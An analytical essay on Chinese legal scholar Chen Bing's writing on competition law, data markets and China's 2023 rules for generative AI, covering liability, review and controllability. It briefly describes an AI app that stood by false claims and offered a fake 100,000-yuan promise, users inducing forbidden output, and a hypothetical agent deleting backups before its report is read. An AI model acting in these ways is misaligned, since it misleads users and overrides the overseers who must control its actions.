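# Chen Bing (陈兵) on Competition Law and the Regulation of Generative AI in China

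## From platform antitrust to AI: Chen Bing's work up to 2023

Chen Bing (陈兵) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on competition law, the rules against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. He is a professor at Nankai University Law School in Tianjin and directs its Competition Law Research Centre. Before generative AI became one of his main subjects, he wrote mostly about digital platforms and the data they collect. Many of his current proposals for AI began in that work.

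Chen was born in 1980 and comes from Jingzhou in Hubei province, according to the author note in his *人工智能场景下消费者保护理路反思与重构* (2019), an early article on consumers and AI. Nankai University, in *Chen Bing* (2021), also listed him as head of the school's economic law department ("economic law" is the Chinese term for the law by which the state regulates markets). Most of the postgraduates who had completed their degrees under him by then had studied at Jilin University in the north-east, where he seems to have taught before. His titles vary slightly between bylines. The newest, on his *美欧未达标准申报制度对我国反垄断的启示* (2026), lists him as director of the centre, vice-dean of the law school and standing council member of the China Law Society's economic law research society. He wrote that piece for his column in the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经). The column's name, 法经兵言, plays on his given name and means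 roughly "Bing on law and economics".

### The concepts he works with

China's competition statute, the Anti-Monopoly Law, took effect in 2008 and was amended in 2022. Cases about market power usually start by defining the relevant market, which is the set of competing products and the geographic area within which an authority measures a firm's strength. This definition can decide a case. For example, DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has a very large share of a market limited to ride-hailing apps, but a smaller share if the market also includes taxis and buses.

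The standard tool for defining a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. The analyst supposes that one firm controls every product in a candidate market and considers whether a small but lasting price rise would be profitable. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market is too narrow, so the analyst adds those products and repeats the test. The test breaks down for free services because a percentage increase in a price of zero is still zero. Some analysts therefore consider a fall in quality or a rise in other burdens on the user instead. Platforms also serve two groups, such as riders and drivers, and a change for one group affects the other. The economists Chen Lin and Zhang Jiacai (2020), in *数字时代中的相关市场理论*, conclude that methods for ordinary one-sided markets do not carry over directly, although market definition can still be the starting point in most cases.

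A firm is dominant if it can control prices or terms in the relevant market, or keep rivals out of it. The law allows dominance but forbids firms from abusing it. In the standard Chinese example, Alibaba made merchants choose between its marketplaces and those of its rivals.

"Concentration of undertakings" is the statutory term for mergers, acquisitions and other gains of control, such as Tencent's plan to merge the game-streaming sites Huya and Douyu. Firms must notify the regulator of larger deals and wait for clearance. Since January 2024, this duty has applied when the parties' combined turnover exceeds 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in China, and at least two of them each exceed 800 million yuan in China. The regulator can also review a smaller deal if it has evidence of harm to competition, as Chen explains in the 2026 column. This power matters for platforms because they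 often buy young companies with little revenue.

Merger review is a form of ex-ante regulation because it takes place before any harm has occurred, whereas a fine for abuse comes afterwards. The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further by placing standing duties on a few very large platforms, known as gatekeepers, whether or not anyone has shown an abuse.

### Platforms: strong enforcement, within limits

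The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority since 2018, began acting against platforms at the end of 2020. On 14 December it imposed the maximum fine on three deals, including Alibaba's purchase of shares in the retailer Yintai, the first such penalties in the digital economy. Guidelines on platforms followed in February 2021. SAMR penalised Alibaba in April and the delivery company Meituan in October for forcing exclusivity on merchants. In July it blocked the Huya–Douyu merger and ordered Tencent to restore competition after its takeover of China Music Corporation, but fined Tencent only 500,000 yuan. Across all industries, the authorities closed 176 monopoly cases in 2021 and collected 23.586 billion yuan in fines.

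These figures come from *Antitrust Regulation Insight*, which Chen wrote in English with Xiaou Fu, a research assistant at his centre, after the amended statute took effect in August 2022. Chen and Fu start with a list of complaints. One is forced exclusivity, or "either-or" choice, for which SAMR punished Alibaba. Another is self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks or promotes its own products above those of the sellers it hosts. A third is algorithmic discrimination, which includes using software to set a customer's price from that customer's data, so that a loyal buyer may pay more than a newcomer. Chen and Fu largely assume that these practices are harmful and focus on how the state should respond. They do not ask, for instance, when an exclusive contract might benefit shoppers.

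They think it should respond firmly, but without letting the campaign displace everything else. They argue that stronger antitrust must not be reduced to antitrust against platforms, since the statute covers the whole economy. Platform regulation is also wider than antitrust, and antitrust includes court cases and companies' own compliance as well as fines. They also warn against chasing short-term regulatory gains at the expense of long-term growth. After a year and a half of high-profile penalties, this was a plea for restraint, though a careful one, since in the same pages they credit lawmakers and agencies with having fully carried out the leadership's policy.

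Chen and Fu's main legal evidence is the amended statute. Article 9 forbids firms to use data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules for monopolistic conduct that the law already prohibits. Article 22 concerns dominant firms, and Chen and Fu word it as making it an abuse to use data or algorithms to set up barriers and restrict others unreasonably. That wording matches the 2021 draft. The enacted text is narrower because it only forbids dominant firms to use such means to commit abuses already on the statute's list. Under the draft, building a barrier out of data could itself be an abuse, whereas under the enacted law an authority still has to show that the conduct is one of the listed abuses.

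Chen and Fu want different kinds of enforcement before and after a violation. Beforehand, officials should rely on guidance, interviews with companies, policy explanations and help with compliance, while respecting platforms' freedom to run their businesses. Their model is SAMR's meetings with the big platforms ahead of the "Double 11" shopping festival in November, where officials discussed false discounts, misleading advertising and limits on merchants' choice of platform before the sales began. After a violation, enforcement should keep strictly to the law, with lists of what is allowed and forbidden and published procedures for opening a case, investigating, holding hearings and announcing results. SAMR should lead, with industry regulators taking part and clear boundaries between agencies so that two of them do not punish the same act. Chen and Fu also hope for real-time digital monitoring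 of the market, which is in tension with their call to respect companies' independence.

Most of this was common ground. Wang Xianlin and Fang Xiang (2021), in *平台经济领域反垄断的趋势、挑战与应对*, had already called for more ex-ante tools and for "inclusive and prudent" enforcement, the Chinese policy principle of giving new industries room and intervening with restraint. They had also warned against swinging from lax to excessive supervision. Whether ex-ante tools should be binding is a harder question. Hou Liyang (2024), in *平台形态演变视域下垄断行为的异化与因应*, thinks they should. Hou argues that ordinary antitrust can deal with conflicts between platforms but fails when a platform uses its role as market organiser to profit at merchants' expense. Hou would therefore ban self-preferencing by "super platforms" outright, and would reverse the burden of proof for "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a young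 rival to remove it. An outright ban would also catch some harmless rankings, but merchants could rely on it, whereas guidance of the kind Chen and Fu describe gives them nothing to enforce.

### Data as raw material and as a source of power

Official Chinese policy treats data as a factor of production, an input to the economy alongside land, labour and capital. Chen accepts this and concludes that firms can therefore fight over data, hoard it and use it to exclude others. The longest early treatment of this idea is *数据要素市场高质量发展的竞争法治推进* (2021), which Chen wrote with Zhao Bingyuan, then a master's student at Nankai. They look for threats to competition in companies, the structure of the market, and government.

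The companies' disputes had mostly reached court as unfair competition cases, which fall under a separate branch of law from antitrust. Chen and Zhao review five judgments and rulings from 2013 to 2020, including Sina Weibo's case against the networking app Maimai for scraping user data. In four of the five, the courts relied mainly on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which they interpreted using "business ethics" or industry custom. Chen and Zhao object that this turns a legal question into a moral one. They want courts to examine how the conduct affects data interests and the market, and to stop requiring that the two parties be direct competitors.

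For antitrust they propose a way round the broken price test. They divide the life of data into stages and treat each as a market of its own:

- For collection, transmission, storage and cleaning, the analyst imagines a rise in the cost of the service and watches whether customers switch.
- For use, the analyst imagines a drop in the quality of algorithms and computing, for example in processing speed or accuracy.
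- For trading and sharing, the variable is the cost of moving the data.

This is more concrete than anything in the English articles, but Chen and Zhao give no numerical example, and one firm often performs all the stages together, which complicates measurement. Their second step is more doubtful. To judge whether conduct harms competition, they would assess the firm's capability at every stage, assuming that greater capability means a greater effect on the market. But a company can have a vast database and excellent algorithms because it serves its customers well. An authority can use capability to identify firms that could harm competition, but it must still show that a firm has done so. Yin Jiguo (2020) is more inclined to keep the existing tools, arguing in *大数据经营者滥用市场支配地位的法律规制* that a presumption of dominance from market share still works well for big-data companies, and that the quality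 and cost tests first need a solution to the measurement problem.

On market structure, Chen and Zhao compare China's regional data exchanges, the first of which opened in Guiyang in 2015. Guiyang admitted only members with more than 5 million yuan in registered capital, while Shanghai required little beyond registration. The exchanges also used different data formats, so sellers had to convert their data to offer it on another exchange. Chen and Zhao want the central government to take over the exchanges and merge them into one national exchange, with energy-intensive functions such as settlement in the resource-rich west and valuation and pricing in the east. A single exchange would remove the barriers between regions. It would also have no competitors, which is a strange thing for a competition lawyer to recommend, and they do not discuss who would keep its fees in check.

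The section on government is the sharpest. Provinces were offering data companies tax relief, land and cheap electricity, while traditional firms that competed with them got much less. Local data bureaus had vague powers they could use to keep outsiders away, and public bodies withheld their own data. Chen and Zhao call this a risk of administrative monopoly, meaning the abuse of public power to restrict competition. China already required agencies to review their policies for such effects, but the agencies mostly did this themselves. Chen and Zhao want legislatures and courts to check the results.

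In December 2023 Chen returned to the subject in English with Yongji Liu, another research assistant. Their paper, *Legal Practices and Development Direction for Anti-Monopoly Supervision of Data in China*, traces the official use of the term "data monopoly" to a 2020 speech in which the banking regulator Guo Shuqing accused large technology firms of using one to disrupt fair competition. In their account, a platform gains power from data by giving away a basic service, following its users' habits in real time, improving the service with what it learns and selling targeted advertising.

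Yet they doubt that holding a lot of data makes a firm a monopoly, because several firms can hold the same data and its value fades. Volume alone therefore does not prove dominance, and an authority also has to consider the data's type, value and validity. For similar reasons, they hesitate to apply the essential facilities doctrine, under which a dominant firm may have to share an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce. They write that it is unclear whether data is an impenetrable barrier to entry.

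They are most troubled by DiDi's 2016 takeover of Uber's Chinese business, which left DiDi with 15 million drivers and 300 million registered users. Chen and Liu write that the Ministry of Commerce investigated and found no violation because the deal fell below the turnover threshold. Chen and Zhao, relying on a 2018 newspaper report, had written that the inquiry still had no result after two years. On either account nobody stopped the deal, and the threshold is clearly weak because turnover is a poor measure of a company whose main asset is its users and their data.

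Their evidence against relying on fines is weaker. They point out that Alibaba and Meituan, whose separate fines together exceeded 20 billion yuan, gained more in market value than they paid. But investors who had feared a harsher penalty will bid up the shares once the fine is known, and the rise does not show whether the company changed its behaviour.

They conclude from this that "moderate" ex-ante supervision should supplement penalties, starting with merger notification standards suited to the digital economy. They also ask for closer coordination between departments, and for data exchanges and registration systems that would help data circulate and so weaken the platforms' control. They reject the European model as politicised and aimed at foreign companies. However, they miscount the gatekeepers, writing of four and "six other tech giants" when the first list, from September 2023,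 had six firms in all. None of the six was European, which fits their suspicion, but a neutral size test would also produce that result because Europe has few giant platforms.

### From data to AI

Chen was writing about AI before the chatbots appeared. In the 2019 article he argued that AI was turning consumers into "prosumers", people who help to make what they buy, because data from their ratings, searches and purchases feeds into design and production. He inferred that consumers were no longer naturally weak, and that the law should stop favouring them and instead balance their interests against those of businesses. He criticised the seven-day right to return online purchases for lacking any check on abuse, proposed a credit system covering buyers as well as sellers, and wanted companies and associations to share the work of an "all-powerful" state.

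The description of data is more convincing than the inference. A buyer who can track a parcel and read reviews knows more than before, but the seller may know the highest price that buyer would pay. Algorithmic discrimination, which Chen and Fu list three years later among the main problems of platforms, depends on that imbalance.

By the end of 2023, Chen had extended his argument about data to generative AI. Chen and Liu mention that the high training costs of GPT models, the type behind ChatGPT, make data even more critical. They also cite the ban on monopolistic use of data and algorithms in that year's Interim Measures, China's rules for generative AI services. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (2025), which Chen wrote with the doctoral student Dong Siyan, applies his earlier arguments to AI more fully. As in the earlier work, high-quality data held by a few large companies is a barrier to newcomers,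 and turnover thresholds miss the important deals, here because many models are free. The paper also raises concerns about local subsidies for computing power, similar to the earlier concerns about provincial favours for data companies.

Chen has changed his position on two points. He and Liu had dismissed the Digital Markets Act as discriminatory, but he and Dong now use it as an example of how to regulate without first defining a market. In 2023 he doubted that the essential facilities doctrine suited data, but he and Dong would now consider using it to judge the dominance of large AI models.

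## His reading of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are China's first rules specifically for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to providers, defined as anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. Providers include companies that offer a model through an API, which lets other firms build products on it. A company or university that develops a model without opening it to the public is exempt.

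*Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (Chen, 2025) goes through the main clauses of the Measures one by one and proposes changes to several. Chen posted the paper in February 2025, but its latest sources are from mid-2023, and he treats the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as a proposal. The arguments therefore date from when the Measures were new and no court had yet applied them.

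### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC had published a stricter draft on its own on 11 April 2023. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, set the two versions side by side. These are the changes that matter most for Chen's argument:

| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society |
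| Training data | Provider guarantees its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Provider retrains the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider stops and removes it, corrects the fault by retraining or other means, and reports it |
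| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | None of their own, but authorities can suspend the service |

Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, infers that the text was softened because officials who favoured AI development had pushed back. About two weeks after the draft came out, a vice-president of the search company Baidu told a conference that the accuracy duty conflicted with how generative AI works, and that early regulation should target illegal uses instead. On 28 April the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI and an "innovation ecosystem" as well as to risk. The CAC approved the softer text on 23 May, and six other departments then signed it. The evidence is mostly the timing of these events, though the extra signatures also support the inference.

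Chen was among the draft's critics. He writes that its duties on providers drew objections "from all walks of life", but the only sources he cites for this are two of his own newspaper columns, from 19 and 25 April.

The revision kept the controls on content, and providers must still uphold "core socialist values". Kawashima also points to a technical document from February 2024 that serves in practice as a guide to the Measures. It bars developers from training on any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful, and requires them to filter all their training data by keyword.

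### Review before launch

Article 17 requires security assessment and algorithm filing. The English version of Chen's paper discusses this requirement under the heading "ex-ante censorship", but the text below uses "ex-ante review", which is what he means. He supports review because it can catch problems early and make a product more credible to the public. But he worries about its scope, because review costs companies money and reviewing too many services would slow research and training. He wants the government to specify which services need review and how the review works.

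He gives no test for where the line should fall. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (Chen and Chen, 2024), which he wrote with Jiaying Chen of the same centre, comes a little closer to giving one. Discussing ethics review, they propose grading services by their safety hazards, the maturity of the technology and its vulnerabilities, but a company could not tell from these criteria whether its own chatbot needs review.

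The July wording is narrower than the draft's, but perhaps not by much. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation comes from a 2018 rule that, in Kawashima's account, covers services such as blogs and chat, so a chatbot open to everyone easily falls under it. Providers had filed 302 services by the end of 2024. Digital Policy Alert counts another 48 that completed filing in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and 72 more in March and April.

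Kawashima cites a *Financial Times* report that officials check before launch whether a model refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or about whether Xi Jinping resembles Winnie-the-Pooh. "Censorship" is therefore a reasonable translation. Chen defends review on grounds of safety, reliability and accountability and does not discuss political testing. Such testing bears on his concern about cost, because a company can measure its own error rate but has to guess which political answers officials will accept.

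The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, partly meets his request for clearer methods. It took effect in November 2025. Chen wants regulators to go further and turn legal rules into machine-readable code, so that software could check software without human subjectivity. That might work for a numerical limit such as the 5 per cent rule, once someone has decided which material counts as harmful. It would not work for a ban on "false and harmful information", because the hard part is judging what is false and harmful.

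### Disclosure to the authorities

Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale, types and labelling of its training data, and how its algorithm works. Chen approves because this lets the state protect privacy before a leak. He also welcomes a sentence the drafters added in July, which requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. But he thinks this isn't enough and wants limits on what inspectors can demand, so that no company has to hand over the key parts of its algorithm.

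The worry is reasonable, because a confidentiality duty helps only if everyone keeps it. Another of his arguments is weaker. He expects disclosure to raise users' trust, and suggests that more detailed disclosure could help copyright owners forbid the crawling of their work or have it removed. However, providers make Article 19 disclosures to officials, not to the public, so a novelist could not rely on them to object to the use of a book. Chen's copyright proposal would need a separate duty to publish.

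Chen and Chen also object to transparency on technical grounds, because models become harder to explain as their parameters and hidden layers multiply. This is a good reason not to require a company to explain why its model produced a given sentence. The objection doesn't apply to disclosing the source and size of the training data, which the company knows.

Chen's main example of the danger to personal data contains a large error. He writes that OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that a leak might have exposed the data of 12 per cent of ChatGPT Plus users. In a post later that week, OpenAI gave the figure as 1.2 per cent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, and it thought that very few of them had had their details shown to someone else. The leaked data included names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Chen concludes from the leak that data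 security problems are "unavoidable", but one software bug, since repaired, is weak evidence for that, even if the 12 per cent figure were correct.

### Accuracy, retraining and the sandbox

Chen prefers the July text on accuracy. He argues that a model cannot tell true from false as a person can, so a guarantee of truth would have forced companies to have people check its output, which would have been very expensive and slow. Kawashima reads the change similarly, arguing that the draft, taken strictly, would have allowed no hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up and presents confidently.

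Chen's heading is about making the accuracy duty concrete, but he does not elaborate on the phrase "effective measures". The Hangzhou Internet Court has since had to work out part of what the duty requires. The legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that in June 2025 a user asked an AI app about a college and got false information about one of its campuses. When he corrected the app, its replies maintained that the information was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the college's own admissions information, its reply conceded the error and suggested that he sue, and he sued for 9,999 yuan.

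The court dismissed the claim around the turn of the year. It held that an AI cannot make a binding promise, either for itself or for the company. On accuracy, the provider had to warn users prominently about the app's limits and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers reliable. It had done both, and neither side appealed, according to a later report in the same newspaper. This test is much more usable than "effective measures", but a standard based on industry practice is weak if the whole industry does little.

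Chen misdescribes the law when he writes that the drafters deleted the clause on retraining because it was unworkable. They removed the three-month deadline and the explicit duty to prevent a repeat, but Article 14 as enacted still requires a provider that finds illegal content to correct the problem through "model optimisation training" or other measures, and to report it to the authorities.

The mistake doesn't affect his proposal, which works just as well as an addition to Article 14. He wants someone to verify that the correction has worked, using a minimum technical threshold, scheduled and surprise monitoring, and a transition period in which testers try to make the model produce the forbidden content again. Without such a check, a company could retrain its model and report that it had done so while changing very little. Testers can only sample the possible prompts, so a clean result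 would show that the fault had become rarer but wouldn't prove that it was gone.

The regulatory sandbox is the only wholly new institution Chen asks for. The idea comes from financial supervision, where authorities let selected firms test a new product under lighter rules, for a limited time and on a limited scale. Chen sees the same conditions in generative AI, where the boundaries are unclear and nobody has yet determined the risks. Regulators could test their rules on a few companies before imposing them on all, and learn things about the technology that only the companies know. The companies could also help set the boundaries. He hopes this will avoid a familiar complaint in China, that an industry dies as soon as the state regulates it.

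The Interim Measures contain no sandbox, although Article 16 calls for supervision suited to innovation. Chen does not specify which duties a company in the sandbox could escape, who would choose the companies, or who would compensate a member of the public harmed during a trial. The choice of companies should especially concern a competition lawyer, because early access to the regulator and a role in writing the rules could give the chosen firms an advantage.

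### Who answers for harmful output

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as an "online information content producer". The term refers to 2019 content rules that list what producers may not put online, and Kawashima reads the clause as extending those rules to generative AI. The article is therefore clearer about a provider's duties to the state than about its duties to a person its chatbot has defamed.

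Chen gives the clause a wider meaning. In his view it makes the provider the producer of whatever the model generates, answerable for the process, the truth of the information and the use of the algorithm. He then cuts this burden down with three rules:

- If the output crosses the state's basic prohibitions, the provider is directly liable and has no excuse. His examples are racial discrimination, the promotion of cults and breaches of the "four basic principles", which include the leadership of the Communist Party. He believes that providers are able to keep such content out.
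- If the output is an ordinary infringement, the provider has a safe harbour. It is liable only if it fails to delete the content promptly and to tell the user to do the same.
- If a user deliberately induces false, illegal or infringing output, the user counts as the producer and bears the liability.

These rules can conflict. Suppose a user spends an hour tricking a chatbot into writing a tract for a banned cult. The user should be liable for inducing it, but the tract also violates a basic prohibition, for which the provider has no excuse. Chen does not settle which rule takes priority. If the provider is always liable in such cases, it has a strong incentive to block any question close to a forbidden subject, including questions from historians.

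The scheme addresses a problem that Chen and Chen take from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 called it the "responsibility gap". The designers and operators of a learning system cannot foresee what it will do after it has learned, so they lack control over it, and the usual basis for blaming them disappears. Chen and Chen answer that people still make choices at every stage of design, development and deployment, so a court can look for fault in those choices. This seems right to me as far as it goes, since somebody at the company chose to release the model without testing it, even though nobody there chose the false sentence.

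They also discuss preventive liability, which means requiring companies to take precautions before any harm occurs. They favour moderate use of it, because heavy precautions would raise costs and discourage innovation. They want courts and lawmakers to look for solutions between banning a technology and tolerating all its harms. The safe harbour in this 2024 paper is therefore stricter than the one in Chen's own paper. A technology provider escapes liability only if it has met its specified duties and taken the necessary steps to prevent risk, so prompt deletion alone would not be enough.

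### A defamatory answer

The difference shows in a simple case. A user asks a chatbot about a lawyer, and the chatbot replies that the lawyer has a criminal conviction, which is false. The answer crosses none of the basic prohibitions, so Chen would class it as ordinary infringement. The user only asked a question and is not to blame. (Had the user ordered a fake news report about the conviction, the user would be liable.)

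The lawyer notifies the provider, which deletes the answer from the stored conversation and tells the user to delete any copy. The provider can restore the answer if the user objects or if it decides that the answer was lawful. If a court later finds the answer defamatory, a provider that deleted it, told the user and did not restore it on its own initiative is not liable. A provider that restored it on its own initiative is liable, as is a user who refused to delete it. The liable provider must then undertake not to produce the "same" content again. Chen would extend the undertaking to "similar" content only for high-risk material, at least until checking becomes cheap enough.

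Deletion doesn't change the model, so the next person who asks about the lawyer may get the same accusation in new words. If "same" means the same sentence, the undertaking is almost useless. If it means the same accusation, the provider has to monitor every answer that mentions the lawyer, which is close to the duty about "similar" content that Chen considers too heavy.

He defends the lighter duty by arguing that a chatbot's answers are private and do not stay on a public page. Each answer does reach only one person, but the model may repeat the accusation to thousands of people separately, and privacy makes it harder for the lawyer to discover the accusation and give notice.

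Chen argues for the safe harbour mainly by analogy with ordinary internet intermediaries. They already have a safe harbour, and generative AI is more autonomous than they are, so he concludes that its providers should have one too. Autonomy makes particular outputs hard to foresee, which is a fair reason to reject strict liability but a poor reason to treat a provider as a host. A host is protected because somebody else wrote the content and the victim can sue that person. In the lawyer's case there is no such person. If the provider deletes the content promptly and the user is innocent, the safe harbour recreates the responsibility gap, because nobody has to compensate the victim for harm done before the notice.

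Chinese courts have since dealt with both kinds of case. The OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes a real case like the lawyer's, in which a court held Baidu liable and ordered an apology. It also describes a case in which an AI search platform displayed links to pirated television programmes but was not held liable, because it acted promptly and had no intent to infringe. The safe harbour therefore protected a platform whose AI linked to other people's material. The Baidu judgment would contradict Chen only if Baidu had removed the accusation promptly after notice, but the different outcomes are what one would expect if the analogy with hosts were weak.

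A copyright case is harder to reconcile with his view. A platform in Hangzhou let users train and share models that produced recognisable pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users supplied the images, so the platform resembled a host much more than a chatbot does. But Hogan Lovells reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the platform's safe-harbour defence and held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable preventive measures. According to CMS, the appeal court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. That was about six weeks before Chen posted his paper.

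The courts agree with him on strict liability. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that in the college case the Hangzhou court treated the generated answer as a service, not a product, and required proof of fault and harm. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) likewise describes a ruling that stops short of strict liability. But the Hangzhou judges looked for fault in the warnings and technical measures the company had in place before the error. Chen's safe harbour would have depended on what the company did after notice, and it might have fared worse under that test. The user complained at once to the chatbot, which told him he was wrong. Chen does not explain whether such a complaint counts as notice. A sensible rule would probably require a complaint through the channel that Article 15 obliges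 providers to set up.

Other scholars have also moved towards prevention. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, a Chinese article on the tort liability of providers, favours fault-based liability, as Chen does, but finds that notice and removal fails systematically when a model generates its content afresh each time. It proposes duties both to respond to complaints and to prevent harm. This is closer to the 2024 paper than to Chen's own, and it suits the lawyer better because a court could ask whether the provider had tested its answers about named people and whether it blocked the accusation once it knew.

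Neither version deals fully with the supply chain. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, argues that the Measures rest on ideas from before large models, when one company typically ran one system for one purpose. Today, the lawyer may have been defamed by an app whose maker rents the model from another firm. The app maker can filter the lawyer's name but may be unable to retrain the model, and the model's owner, who can retrain it, may never see the complaint. Both are providers under Article 22. Chen and Chen distinguish technology providers from service providers, but they do not say which must act on the lawyer's notice, or whether one must pass it to the other.

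## Trustworthy AI and the question of a general AI law

The Interim Measures govern services that companies already offer to the public. In *China's Legal Practices Concerning Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bing Chen and Jiaying Chen ask how China's law should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They posted a first version on 8 July 2024 and a revised one on 16 July, and the journal *Laws* published the final text on 12 September.

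### What they mean by AGI

Narrow AI performs one kind of task. AGI, as Chen and Chen define it, could learn, reason and adapt to new situations as a person does, without anyone programming it for each field. They accept that no system had fully reached this level, though they mention scholars who thought some generative models had come close. Yet in their abstract they describe ChatGPT as representative of an existing "AGI industry", and most of their examples come from ordinary generative AI.

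A reviewer pointed this out. Chen and Chen replied that AGI was their focus and that they had checked the text for confusion between the two terms. In several places, though, they had only replaced "generative AI" with "AGI". For example, they warned in the preprint that generative AI may encourage large technology companies to expand up and down the supply chain, and in the published version they gave the same warning about AGI. The paper is easier to follow when read as a study of chatbots, with AGI as the reason for urgency.

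Both preprints said that people may find it hard to control increasingly general AI, or even to take part in "intelligent production". The published version omits this sentence, although no reviewer had asked for the cut. It warns instead that AGI could cause a more severe crisis of trust and industrial accidents that endanger lives.

### The crisis of trust

Chen and Chen believe that AI already faces such a crisis. Nobody can see how a model reaches its answers, the answers may be biased or false, and companies may misuse the data they collect. Because the technology makes it easy to forge papers and spread rumours, people may also start to distrust work made without AI. Chen and Chen fear that this will hold the industry back.

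Neither they nor Chen in his own paper measures public trust, and the industry has grown quickly anyway. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). People use plenty of products they distrust, so downloads don't prove trust. It also follows that distrust won't necessarily drive users away from a careless product, which is a better argument for regulation than the one Chen and Chen make.

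Besides ethics and liability, they worry about three things:

- **Intellectual property.** If the rights in training data are unclear, developers may take whatever they like at the creators' expense. If the rights are too strong, nobody may be able to assemble a training set. Chen and Chen leave the balance open.
- **Data.** Most training text is in English or Chinese, so other languages are poorly represented. Scraping the web also sweeps up personal information.
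- **Algorithms.** Attackers can manipulate a model, for instance by feeding malicious comments to a recommendation system. Developers often can't tell which data influenced an answer, and bias can enter through their own choices or through users' feedback.

The National Data Administration has since taken up the first of these. On 26 November 2026 it published draft opinions with twelve measures, reported in Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The measures would apply China's data property rules to AI, support the lawful use of data in training and encourage companies to pay for that data.

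### Four elements of trustworthiness

Chen and Chen name four elements of trustworthy AI. Stability means making correct decisions despite environmental noise or deliberate attacks, and interpretability means making decisions that humans can understand. Privacy means preventing leaks of information about individuals or groups, and fairness means allowing for individual differences and treating groups equitably.

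Chen and Chen acknowledge that the technology companies Ant Group and JD.com had already promoted the same four qualities. That may explain why the list describes the product and includes no right to contest a decision or to have an outsider inspect the system. The published version adds that an AI's goals must align with human goals and its actions with human values. This standard is much more demanding, but they offer no way to test whether a system meets it.

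The elements also conflict. A company that wants to know whether its model treats ethnic groups equally needs data on ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. Interpretability is also hard to reconcile with Chen and Chen's technical objection to greater transparency, which they also say would discourage innovation. A law could require an explanation when a model helps to refuse someone a loan and require less when it suggests a recipe, but they don't draw this distinction.

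Their main remedy for ethical risk is review by someone other than the developer, which they argue puts more pressure on companies than self-assessment. They cite with approval the draft rules on ethics review that the Ministry of Science and Technology published in April 2023. But the final rules, in force since December 2023, still rely partly on self-assessment, because an institution's own ethics committee does most of the reviewing and outside experts re-examine only a list of higher-risk projects.

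Chen and Chen also want the state to grade data by type and risk and protect each grade accordingly. This is sensible before training starts, when a company can still exclude medical records. It is harder to do afterwards, because a model's parameters mix what it learned from all its data, without any record of the grades. They question a rule that bars apps from collecting personal information solely to improve a service or develop a product. The rule protects privacy but limits the supply of training data, and they say only that it needs careful thought.

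Finally, they propose a national oversight committee for the industry, which would help the authorities register and audit algorithms and hold companies to account. The committee would have the expertise that officials lack. It might also consist largely of people from the companies it audits, and Chen and Chen don't discuss who would appoint its members.

### Security, reliability and controllability

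In his own paper on the Interim Measures, Chen sets out three goals the law should make AI meet. One is security, which covers both the system and the people responsible for it. Data must not leak during collection, labelling or model training, and providers must train their staff and encrypt their databases. Chen would reduce or remove a provider's responsibility in cases of malicious attack. This fits badly with the 2024 paper, which treats resistance to attack as part of trustworthiness. Excusing only providers that had taken reasonable precautions would be more consistent.

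Reliability means that a system follows law and ethics and makes accurate, fair and safe decisions. Chen hopes that AI will avoid some human bias and irrationality but accepts that it will always have flaws, so the standard for reliability should rise as the technology improves.

Controllability bears most directly on AGI. Humans must keep the right to decide whether and how an AI generates something, whether they are providers, users or regulators. Chen sees this as a continuing process and uses ChatGPT to illustrate it:

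1. The provider assesses residual risk, the danger that remains despite existing safeguards. It looks at the model's weaknesses, bias, threats to privacy and possible abuse.
2. It reduces that risk by monitoring the system, fixing faults, improving the training data and letting users report problems.
3. It grades access. Ordinary users get basic functions, while trained users with a suitable purpose get more once the provider has checked who they are.
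4. It checks the output and filters or corrects misleading and offensive answers, perhaps in real time.

Under this scheme, a virologist who asks about a dangerous virus could get a full answer, while an anonymous user who asks the same question could get a basic one or none. This is a reasonable defence against misuse, but it does little about a system that does something its operators never wanted.

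Graded access restricts who can use the AI but not what the AI may do. Output checks help only when the harm lies in an answer that someone can read in time and understand. An AI agent working on a company's servers could delete the backups before anyone reads its report, and a system more capable than its checkers might produce a plan whose dangers they miss. Controlling such a system would also require limits on its permissions, human approval for irreversible steps and a reliable way to shut it down. Chen discusses none of these, and he doesn't say how much residual risk should stop a release.

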